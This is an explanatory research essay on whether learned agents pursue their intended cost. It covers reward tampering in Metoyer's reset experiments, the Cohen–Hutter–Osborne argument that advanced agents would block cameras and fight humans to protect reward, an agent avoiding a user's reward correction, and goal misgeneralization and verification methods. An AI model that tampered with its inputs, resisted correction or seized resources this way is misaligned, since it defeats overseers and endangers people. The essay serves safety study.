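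LeCun's planner has more in common with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a fixed function of its observations. This agent also uses the box, to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because the box gives it no information about the outside world.

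Practical versions of curiosity are easier to fool than the ideal one, so this supports LeCun's curiosity drive less than it might seem. Metoyer recounts an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which curious agents could change the channel on a television. The television drastically slowed their learning, although they sometimes still ended up doing the task.

### Metoyer's reset experiments

The best experimental evidence on a built-in drive comes from *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the study in which Metoyer's event detector had to pass 53 tests before training. His agents have four needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. At every step it grows by a refill rate g, and the matching event e (1 if it happened, otherwise 0) reduces it by a relief s:

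hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g − s·eₜ, kept between 0 and 1

The total need N is a weighted sum of squares, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

N(h) = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

rₜ = N(hₜ) − N(hₜ₊₁)

The agent trains on this reward plus the reward for finishing the task. N plays the part of the intrinsic cost.

Metoyer chose the twelve weights, reliefs and refill rates by automated search. He ran two searches of 120 candidates each, one random and one with CMA-ES, an optimiser that concentrates its samples around the best candidates so far. He scored each candidate by training agents with it on two MiniGrid tasks, three runs per task. He then retested the top three from each search on fresh runs and froze the best. On a third task that the search had not used, agents trained with the CMA-ES winner had an average success rate over training of 0.457, compared with 0.004 for agents trained on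 the task reward alone.

He then retrained 40 agents with the frozen reward on DoorKey, each from a different random seed. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For 20 of the agents, an action that normally does nothing set all four needs to zero. This action was always available and carried no penalty.

Pressing the reset on the first step gives the agent the most reward that any behaviour can earn over an episode. The frozen weights are 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so N starts at 0.25 × 2.558, or about 0.64, and the press yields all of it at once. An agent that earns this reward without the reset collects it in parts: about 0.16 for the first pickup, 0.24 for the first drop, 0.10 for the first door and 0.14 for the first new view. Pressing again later gains nothing overall, because only the need for new views grows back, and the agent loses exactly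 as much reward while it grows as the next press returns.

Metoyer predicted before the test, from the sign of that opening payoff, that learning would collapse, and it did. The mean area under the learning curve (the success rate averaged over training) was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 agents without the reset learned the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did. Agents trained on the task reward alone, in a separate set of runs, averaged 0.286, so the drive helped learning without the reset and hindered it with the reset.

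Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they were not just pressing it repeatedly. Their choices overall were still close to random, and they had never properly learned the task.

### Failure when success pays more

This behavior did not maximize the reward. The shortest solution to a DoorKey layout typically takes about 17 steps, and finishing that fast earns about 0.98 from the task. An agent that pressed once and then solved the task would earn about 1.6 in total, while one that never solved it could earn at most 0.64.

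Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, had examined this gap more carefully in an earlier study, with a reward he designed by hand. It had three needs with equal weights and a ceiling of 0.75. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without a reset action, but only 2 of 80 did with one. In a second task, the numbers were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. To find out what the reward favoured, he computed solutions for 200 layouts of each task. On every layout, an agent that pressed once or twice and also solved the task would earn at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of them. (Because of the gaps in this study's event detector, its numbers are not directly comparable with the later ones.)

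Metoyer suggests an explanation that he hasn't tested. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, so its needs stay low without any skill. It rarely reaches the goal by chance, and the frequent relief from resets may mask the learning signal from those few successes. If he is right, an agent can learn to tamper without planning to. An analysis of incentives would not predict this, because it describes the agent that does best under the reward, and training may never produce that agent.

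Penalizing the agent for each press fixed the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, and with 0.1 all 20 did. But a designer can penalize only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. The reward search never included the reset and so gave no protection against it.

The experiments used small grid worlds, and all the agents learned with one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The experimenter also built the shortcut and placed it one action away, whereas a robot would have to discover how to block its camera. The agents learned from rewards they had already received and did not plan, so the results apply most directly to the parts of LeCun's agent that learn from past costs.

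### The argument that advanced agents would tamper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that much more capable agents would tamper on purpose. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a box that displays a number measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience whether the reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, but it can test this by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. The reward goes up, which shows that it is the number the camera sees. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anybody from removing it. More energy and resources would always make the paper a little safer, so the agent's interests now conflict with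 everyone else's.

Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that such an agent would kill everyone if six assumptions hold. The first three are that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, rationally weighs what it would gain and lose by learning, and has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer. The other three are that it loses little by testing that hypothesis against the alternative, that its actions are varied enough to make interference possible in practice, and that it can usually beat less capable opponents, such as us, when winning is possible.

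One objection is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all, a question that the podcast Hear This Idea discusses in its interview with Cohen. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so the agent may end up pursuing something else, such as delivered parcels. It could then understand that blocking the camera would raise its reward and still not try to do it, like the people in Byrnes's example who refuse an addictive drug. This objection is good for policies trained by reinforcement but weaker for a planner, which searches for whatever minimises its computed cost.

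Another objection, about the missing bias, is that the argument concerns an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards, while LeCun's planner has its cost function from the start. That removes the ambiguity about the function but not about its input. The world model still has to learn whether h depends on people in the street or on people in the picture, and the two agree as long as nothing blocks the camera.

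Cohen and colleagues also consider several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and agents that avoid risk, and raise concerns about each. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has an agent that meets all six assumptions. Metoyer's results neither confirm nor refute the argument. His agents failed without any of the abilities the argument requires, and the best strategy in his tasks was to press the button and then do the job.

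### Scoring the future with the present cost function

A planner can be designed to avoid one form of tampering by scoring every future state with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where R(Sₜ; Θₜ) is the reward that the function in force at time t gives to the state Sₜ. Schmidhuber's agent, planning at time k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which applies the function in force at time k to every future state.

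Suppose that the delivery robot could rewrite its cost function to return zero for everything. A planner that scores futures with its present function would consider the idea as follows:

1. The world model predicts what would happen if the robot rewrote the function and then drove past the bus stop.
2. The planner passes the predicted states to the present function, 100h + 0.1d.
3. The function has no term for the contents of the robot's memory, so the rewriting itself changes nothing in the score.
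4. The predicted drive still has a 5% risk and a length of 40 metres, so the plan costs 9, just as it would without the rewriting.

The loop costs 5, so the robot takes the loop. LeCun's planner already works in this way. The table compares this plan with the parcel trick, assuming that the robot can still steer with its other sensors:

| Plan | Cost the module will later return | Present function, applied to the predicted picture | Present function, applied to the predicted street |
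|---|---|---|---|
| Take the loop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drive past the bus stop | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rewrite the function, then drive past | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Block the camera, then drive past | 4 | 4 | 9 or more |

An agent that judges plans with its present function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but blocking the camera still looks like the best plan if the predicted state describes what the camera will show. Ring and Orseau make the same point in a footnote, where they say that Schmidhuber's design would not keep an agent away from the delusion box. Using the present function would not prevent Metoyer's reset either, because the needs are inputs to N. A planner that applied the unchanged formula to a state with all needs at zero would rate that state as excellent.

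Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's solution of computing the cost from the agent's belief about the world instead of from its observations. A robot that remembers seeing passengers a moment ago, and knows that it has just put a parcel in front of its camera, should still believe that the passengers are there. The cost function then has to interpret that belief correctly, even after retraining changes how the world model represents it. The world model will learn to track hidden passengers only if later observations sometimes show whether it was right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

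The planners that researchers have built let the agent interfere with what the cost module reads. DINO-WM's cost is the distance to a goal picture, so a delivery robot built like it could reach distance zero by holding a photograph of the customer's doorstep up to its camera. Present systems don't do this, presumably because their training data contain nothing like it and their actions are too limited.

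The critic can also reintroduce an incentive to tamper, because it learns from costs the module has returned. If low costs followed whenever something blocked the camera, the critic will predict low costs for a robot with a blocked camera, and the planner will add that estimate to its total.

Protecting the function can also prevent useful corrections. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent starts with a faulty reward for collecting rocks, and a user is waiting to change it to a reward for collecting diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its function will never change accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The same problem can arise with LeCun's configurator, without any human correction. A robot in its "urgent" mode, with a low weight on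 h, has a reason to delay the return to normal weights if it can foresee how they will change its plans.

### When tampering is silent

Metoyer's agents with the reset earned an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, close to the ceiling of 0.6396. The agents without it earned 0.592. Developers who watched only this number would have concluded that the agents with the reset were better. Metoyer could see the failure only because he also used the simulator, rather than the agent's needs, to record whether each agent had reached the goal. Tampering is silent when the recorded cost improves and nobody measures the result of the task separately.

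Some tasks already have a separate measurement. For example, customers complain when their parcels don't arrive. Guardrails are harder to check, because a robot that has blocked its camera will usually still get past the bus stop without hitting anyone. Its log will show a lower risk than before, and its deliveries will be quicker. A count of near misses from street cameras would reveal the problem, as long as the developers keep the count out of the robot's cost. If they added it as a term, the robot would have a reason to interfere with the street cameras too.

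Counting suspicious actions can be an unreliable test for tampering. Metoyer had decided in advance to treat more than one press per episode as a sign of tampering, but an agent acting at random would have pressed far more often than that. He learned much more by comparing agents with and without the reset. Developers can do the same in a simulator by giving only some agents an easy way to corrupt an input and comparing how well the two groups do the task.

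## Do the critic and the policy follow the cost?

Even when the cost module computes the right formula from accurate inputs, two learned components, the critic and the policy, also affect what the delivery robot does. Both can learn from the module's output, directly or through the planner's choices, but neither contains the module's formula. What they learn depends on which streets the robot has driven along.

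### How a critic learns from the module

The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after every step instead of waiting for the whole future to arrive. When the robot moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, the module returns a cost cₜ₊₁, and the critic revises its estimate for the state the robot has just left:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[cₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

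Suppose the robot passes points A, B and C and then drops off a high kerb, for which the module returns 100. All the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trip only C changes, from 0 to 50. On the second, B rises to 25 and C to 75. On the third, A rises to 12.5, B to 50 and C to 87.5. The drop affects the estimate one point further back on each trip, and with enough trips all three estimates approach 100.

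The robot has to fall off the kerb several times before the critic can predict a fall early enough to help the planner. It should not have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them. The term 100h helps because it penalizes risk as well as actual collisions, so the critic can learn from near misses as long as h is right. For a kind of accident that h has never registered, the critic can only extrapolate from other costs.

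The estimates also assume that the robot will keep behaving as it did while the critic was learning. If it always drove slowly past the school gate, the costs there were low, and the critic learned to predict a low cost there. If the planner later makes the robot drive faster, the critic still predicts the same low cost.

Developers often use the temporal-difference error to check whether a critic is improving, but this error can be small even when the critic is far off. If V is 10 too low throughout a district, then V(sₜ) and V(sₜ₊₁) are both 10 too low on steps within it, and the two errors nearly cancel. The average temporal-difference error on those steps is only (1 − γ) × 10, or 0.1 when γ is 0.99. Yet a planner comparing a plan that ends inside the district with one that ends outside it misjudges the difference by the full 10. The temporal-difference error shows the full 10 only on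 steps that leave the district or complete a delivery, which is easy to miss in an average over a long trip.

### Harm beyond the horizon

Suppose a ramp would save the robot 10 metres, worth 1 unit of cost, but is too steep for its brakes. The robot would still be rolling harmlessly when the plan ends, and for 50 steps after that, before it ran into people at the bottom at a cost of 100. The module's own scores for the planned steps contain no sign of this, so only V can keep the robot off the ramp. A cost that arrives after k other steps counts as γᵏ times its size:

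| Discount factor γ | 100 after 50 steps counts as | 100 after 500 steps counts as | Delay at which 100 counts as less than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | almost nothing | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 60 | 0.7 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 95 | 61 | 4,603 steps |

With γ at 0.9, a perfectly trained critic adds 0.5 for the collision. That is less than the 1 unit the ramp saves, so the robot takes it. With γ at 0.99, the critic adds about 60 and the robot stays away. Replanning often corrects this short-sightedness because a collision counts for more as it gets closer, but by then this robot is already on the ramp.

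The discount factor has changed the objective, even though the critic has made no error. The total J in the first section counted every cost at full weight. The specification therefore has to state γ and the length of a time step, and a verifier has to check both in the critic's training code. Suppose engineers make the robot decide ten times a second instead of once and leave γ at 0.99. Fifty seconds now span 500 steps, so the collision counts as 0.7 instead of 60, although the cost function is unchanged. To keep the old weighting, they would have to raise γ to about 0.999.

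### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a correct reward and then moved the object that earned it. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random place the agent could reach. The agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

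Counting coins can make such an agent look better than it is, because the coin is often on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped up and down endlessly at the end, with the coin to its left.

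When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the misses further.

The researchers also examined the critic, which in this experiment estimates future reward, so a high number is good. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. Training on one correct reward had produced a critic that assigned high value to the wall and a policy that moved right, so repairing the critic would not necessarily repair the policy.

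The maze experiments had similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result in a simplified maze. A third agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to collect the keys in its own inventory display.

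All this differs from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of the agent. On a small grid, they built one path that heads efficiently for the wrong square and another that wanders at random until it reaches a familiar route. They calculated a 99.99% probability that the first came from a goal-directed agent, and 7% for the second. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

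### An agent that received its penalties and carried on

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. Each correct sphere gave a reward and each wrong one a penalty, and the agent received its past reward as an input. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. In the test, the partner visited them in a wrong order, and the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

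A frozen cost module could similarly return an accurate, high cost at every step while the policy acts without using it. A working module whose output reaches the agent is not evidence that the cost affects what the agent does.

In other examples, the wrong goal shows up without anyone altering the environment. One agent collected apples in a world with monsters and used shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Another agent learned to chop trees, and while it was clumsy, getting better at chopping was the right aim. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest, and it took a long time to learn to chop less.

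LeCun's agent trains its fast policy to copy the planner, and Shah and colleagues' test of Gopher, a large language model, suggests that imitation can also produce these failures. They gave Gopher ten worked dialogues in which a computer asks for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When the expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked a question first ("What's 6?"). The examples fitted two rules, and the model followed the wrong one. Planned trips along quiet streets can likewise fit both "avoid people" and "stay near the wall".

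### How much variety is enough?

Newer experiments show that the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on levels of which only a fraction α distinguished the true goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. If returns run from 0 to 1, pursuing only the proxy lowers an agent's average training return by at most α. If one level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, the loss is at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may settle on the proxy.

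In two of the three environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. For the delivery robot, the streets that distinguish the two goals are those where people queue along the walls, and recorded trips may include very few such streets.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for such cases deliberately. A second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels and favours those with high regret, where the agent's return is far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese is therefore trained on more and more levels in which the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels considered.

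Their practical versions fell short of this. The most flexible adversary, when given the best possible return on each level, prevented the failure at every positive share of goal-separating levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best return from scores the agent had already achieved, it did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests, where agents rarely achieved high scores by luck. An adversary that could only replay existing levels also couldn't prevent the failure if none of them separated the goals. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels, where a hand-written cost is least likely to have been tested much.

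Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when developers train an agent twice. In small mazes, 108 agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and gave each object a single score to summarise the agent's preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never had to compare in training.

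Those preferences depended on the agent's training history. After the second stage, the agent still preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned much less about the new features. So a developer who changes the robot's cost and retrains the old policy may get a policy that still partly pursues the old objective.

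Most of these agents gave more weight to shape than to colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose colour. Both studies used convolutional networks and the same family of training algorithm, so a simple rule about which feature networks prefer would have failed in one of them. Brown and Young simulate how a few hidden preferences change during training, and report that the simulation predicts the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training history it was not fitted to. If the method worked outside mazes with a few colours and shapes, developers could forecast some wrong goals before deployment.

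### Does the reward become the goal?

Researchers disagree about how often training on a reward produces an agent whose goal is that reward, partly because they have different architectures in mind.

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this does not make reward the agent's goal. For example, a robot might get reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Its network has been processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the computations that handle rubbish. Thoughts about reward played no part in the robot's decision, so training does not strengthen them. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred getting reward without binning the rubbish to binning the rubbish without getting reward.

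Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The CoinRun results fit this argument well, since the wall always accompanied the coin.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent acts from a trained policy without planning. He also says he had not analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent the idea of reward. He accepts that some algorithms lead to the best policy for a reward if they keep passing estimates back through every state, as the warning about the kerb moved from C to A. But he objects that a real agent cannot explore everything and would be foolish to try.

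Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider networks that learn to plan in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches for good parameters. If the resulting network itself searches through options for the best one, it is a mesa-optimiser, and it needs an objective to judge them by. Nobody wrote that objective, and it may differ from the one used in training. Turner's argument is compatible with this, since it concerns whether the learned objective will be reward, not whether one exists. The CoinRun agents are weak evidence for learned search, because a habit of running right explains their behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

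Byrnes's post on LeCun's design, which was not a reply to Turner, describes a different relationship between signal and behaviour from the one Turner describes. In Byrnes's account, the agent evaluates every new plan using an estimate that training has fitted to the cost. Still, Byrnes does not claim that the agent must pursue whatever the intrinsic cost module would score best. He writes that his heroin scenario does not immediately imply that the agent would want to bring it about. He and Turner both allow that the learned goal may differ from the signal.

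| What chooses the action | What ranks the options | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained on reward, without planning | Nothing explicit, only tendencies that reward strengthened | Turner |
| A network that has learned to search | An objective inside the network that nobody wrote | Hubinger and colleagues |
| A planner that scores plans with a critic alone | The critic's estimate of future cost | Byrnes |
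| LeCun's Mode-2 planner | The fixed cost up to the horizon and the critic beyond it | Byrnes, for the part beyond the horizon |
| LeCun's Mode-1 policy | Tendencies copied from the planner's choices | Turner, with imitation in place of reward |

In Mode-2, the agent optimises the cost computed on predicted states, up to the horizon. Turner's title does not describe that part of the agent, because a hand-written search compares these costs directly.

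### What planning with the explicit cost removes

LeCun's answer to unreliable policies is to plan with the explicit cost, which removes one important failure. Suppose the policy that keeps close to walls meets a queue of people along one. Acting alone, it drives the robot into the queue. If it only suggests that path to the planner, the world model predicts, say, h = 0.3, and the plan has a cost of 30 before distance is added. A path along the empty kerb has a cost of perhaps 5, so the robot takes that path. The robot needs no earlier experience of queues, provided that the forecast is right.

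The policy's suggestions can still do some harm. A search that starts beside the wall may cover only small variations and never reach the kerb. Developers can reduce this risk by also starting the search from points that the policy did not choose.

An agent in CoinRun that planned with the true reward would turn back for a coin within its planning horizon if its world model predicted the effect of touching it. For a more distant coin, the agent would depend on the critic. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined gave the coin no weight, so an agent planning with it would go to the wall again.

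With a longer planning horizon, the agent relies less on the critic and more on the world model. If each predicted step has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, a 20-step forecast has a 67% chance of containing none, and a 100-step forecast only 13%. A better world model also doesn't make up for a bad critic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward model used in planning is biased, better predictions can make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

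*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets and use an estimator to reject bad ones. According to the paper, this reduces both incompetence and the pursuit of wrong goals. Developers would also have to verify that the estimator correctly judges which targets the agent can reach.

Speed is the greatest remaining difficulty. The planner that Tian and colleagues tested needed 9,000 forecasts for one plan. A robot has the least time to plan when a child runs in front of it, so designers will be most tempted to let the fast policy act alone when the guardrail matters most. The policy also copies the planner imperfectly, and a small deviation can take the robot into a situation that never arose on the planner's trips. If the designers later raise the weight on h, Brown and Young's results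 are a reason to train the new policy from scratch rather than from the old one.

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people when the models disagree, though they warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious. The delivery robot could stop, if stopping is safe, and defer to its planner before deferring to people. An explicit cost also lets developers check the shortcut afterwards. They can run the planner on a recorded situation for as long as it needs, then subtract the cost of its best plan from the cost of what the policy did. This difference estimates the regret that Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary needs, and developers can add the worst cases to the next round of training. But both costs come from the same world model and critic. If the model predicts that people in a queue will step aside, the planner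 will also drive at them, and the estimated regret will be zero.

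## Can behaviour show which objective drives an agent?

Developers cannot always work out the robot's objective by watching what it does in the street. Many different cost functions produce the same behaviour, and watching for longer does not always narrow them down. Observation therefore may not reveal an error that the policy and the planner share.

### What watching leaves open

Suppose observers know that the delivery robot minimises wh + 0.1d but don't know the weight w. When it takes the loop at the bus stop, they learn that w is at least 20, since with a lower weight it would drive past the passengers. When the robot drives past the passengers because the only safe way round is 60 metres longer, the observers learn that w is at most 120. They would learn nothing about w from trips through empty streets.

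Researchers call the task of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. For an environment with finitely many states, a reward R belongs to the set if

(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every action a, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a holds the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and V is the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each state. The inequality requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as good, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy,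 and suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That reward is a reasonable guess about what the agent pursues, but it is not enough for verification.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even after unlimited observation. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Another reward R₂ fits its behaviour equally well if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

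E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ(s) is the best total that the agent can reach from s under R₂. The other actions have to fall short of it, but they can do so by any amount. The robot would take the loop whether the direct route cost 9 or 9,000. Potential shaping accounts for some of the rewards that fit, but there are many more.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If the probability of each action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action, the frequency of a mistake shows how bad the mistake is under the agent's objective. This inference works only if the mistakes follow that pattern. A planner that searches at random also misses good routes because it never sampled them. Behaviour reveals very little about the reward in places the agent never visits. That reward can be almost anything, provided it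 isn't high enough to attract the agent.

The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose one cost function assigns 100 to hitting somebody and another assigns 5 to every trip past the bus stop. While the collision risk there is 5%, both average 5 per trip, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. If rain makes the pavement slippery and raises the risk to 20%, the first averages 20 and the second still averages 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state after the action, as a collision cost does. Their results also suggest combining data from several environments, which here means watching the robot in the rain as well.

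### When the agent's competence is unknown

These results assume that observers know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. If they don't, they can't tell whether a robot that drives past the passengers has a cost that gives too little weight to risk, a world model that predicted no risk, or a planner that never tried the loop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is its reward and p is its planner, which here means anything that turns a reward into a policy, however badly. Observers see only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward, some p produces the policy from the reward, because p could ignore the reward and always return that policy.

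Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They argue that some absurd pairs are among the simplest available. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They also show that reversing the sign of both parts of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to the program's length and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A robot that tries to endanger pedestrians but always chooses the worst action for that goal drives exactly like one that competently protects them. Observing the agent in more environments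 may not show which explanation is right. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the agent's rationality or its reward, which can't come from observation alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, and nobody can inspect a person's planner. Developers can inspect the planner in an agent like LeCun's, because its search procedure is ordinary code, so they can rule out one that maximises cost instead of minimising it. The search can still overlook good plans, though. A trained policy is harder to check because it has no separate planner to inspect.

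### Choosing the questions

Unlike an observer who knows nothing about the agent's objective, a verifier already knows which cost the agent is supposed to have, and can choose situations in which a wrong cost would show in the agent's behaviour.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, a short set of questions that works for any robot. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy loses at most ε of the total reward available under the human's reward function. Exact alignment means that ε is 0. Their main result assumes that the tester knows this reward function and that the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own. Both rewards must also be weighted sums of the same features, such as h and d for the delivery robot. The tester builds the questions as follows:

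1. Compute the best policy under the intended reward.
2. In every state, pair each optimal action with each worse one.
3. For each pair, calculate how much of each feature the robot would accumulate after either action if it then followed the best policy, and take the difference.
4. Multiply each feature's difference by the robot's weight for it, add the results, and require the sum to be above 0.
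5. Discard every requirement that follows from the others.

If w′ is the list of the robot's weights and each row of the matrix Δ holds the differences for one remaining requirement, the robot passes when every entry of Δw′ is above 0. Brown and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under a passing robot's reward is also optimal under the intended reward. The strict inequality excludes a robot whose reward is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward. A robot that fails may still behave well, because the test can reject one that merely prefers one of several equally good actions.

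A tester can check a robot's objective without seeing its weights by asking which of two trajectories it prefers. In a small island world, the intended reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each cell of land and −50 for each cell of water. The tester only needs to ask whether the robot prefers finishing to crossing more land, and whether it prefers land to water.

Developers can get answers to such questions directly from LeCun's cost module, since it scores any trajectory they give it. The answers verify the module's preferences, but the claim that the whole agent acts on them still rests on the assumption of optimal action. If testers can only sample the agent's actions, no finite number of queries can establish exact alignment, because an agent that acts at random may happen to choose correctly in every test.

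Tests based only on actions can still be useful. In random grid worlds, Brown and colleagues found that tests that asked about weights or trajectories were perfectly accurate, and that one way of choosing states for action queries came close. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests were also perfectly accurate, and one needed only six questions. A small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

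They also prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to check ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. However, the robot must act optimally in both, and the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, which nobody can do with a city.

For the delivery robot, one well-chosen test can replace thousands of trips. A test at h = 0.05 reveals the centimetre error, because a robot with the correct code takes a 10-metre detour to remove that much risk and a robot with the error does not. This test would not reveal a weight of 1,000 instead of 100, because a robot with that weight also takes the detour. Two tests near the correct code's threshold of h = 0.01 would reveal both errors. If the robot takes the detour at h = 0.011 and declines it at h = 0.009, its weight must be between about 91 and 111.

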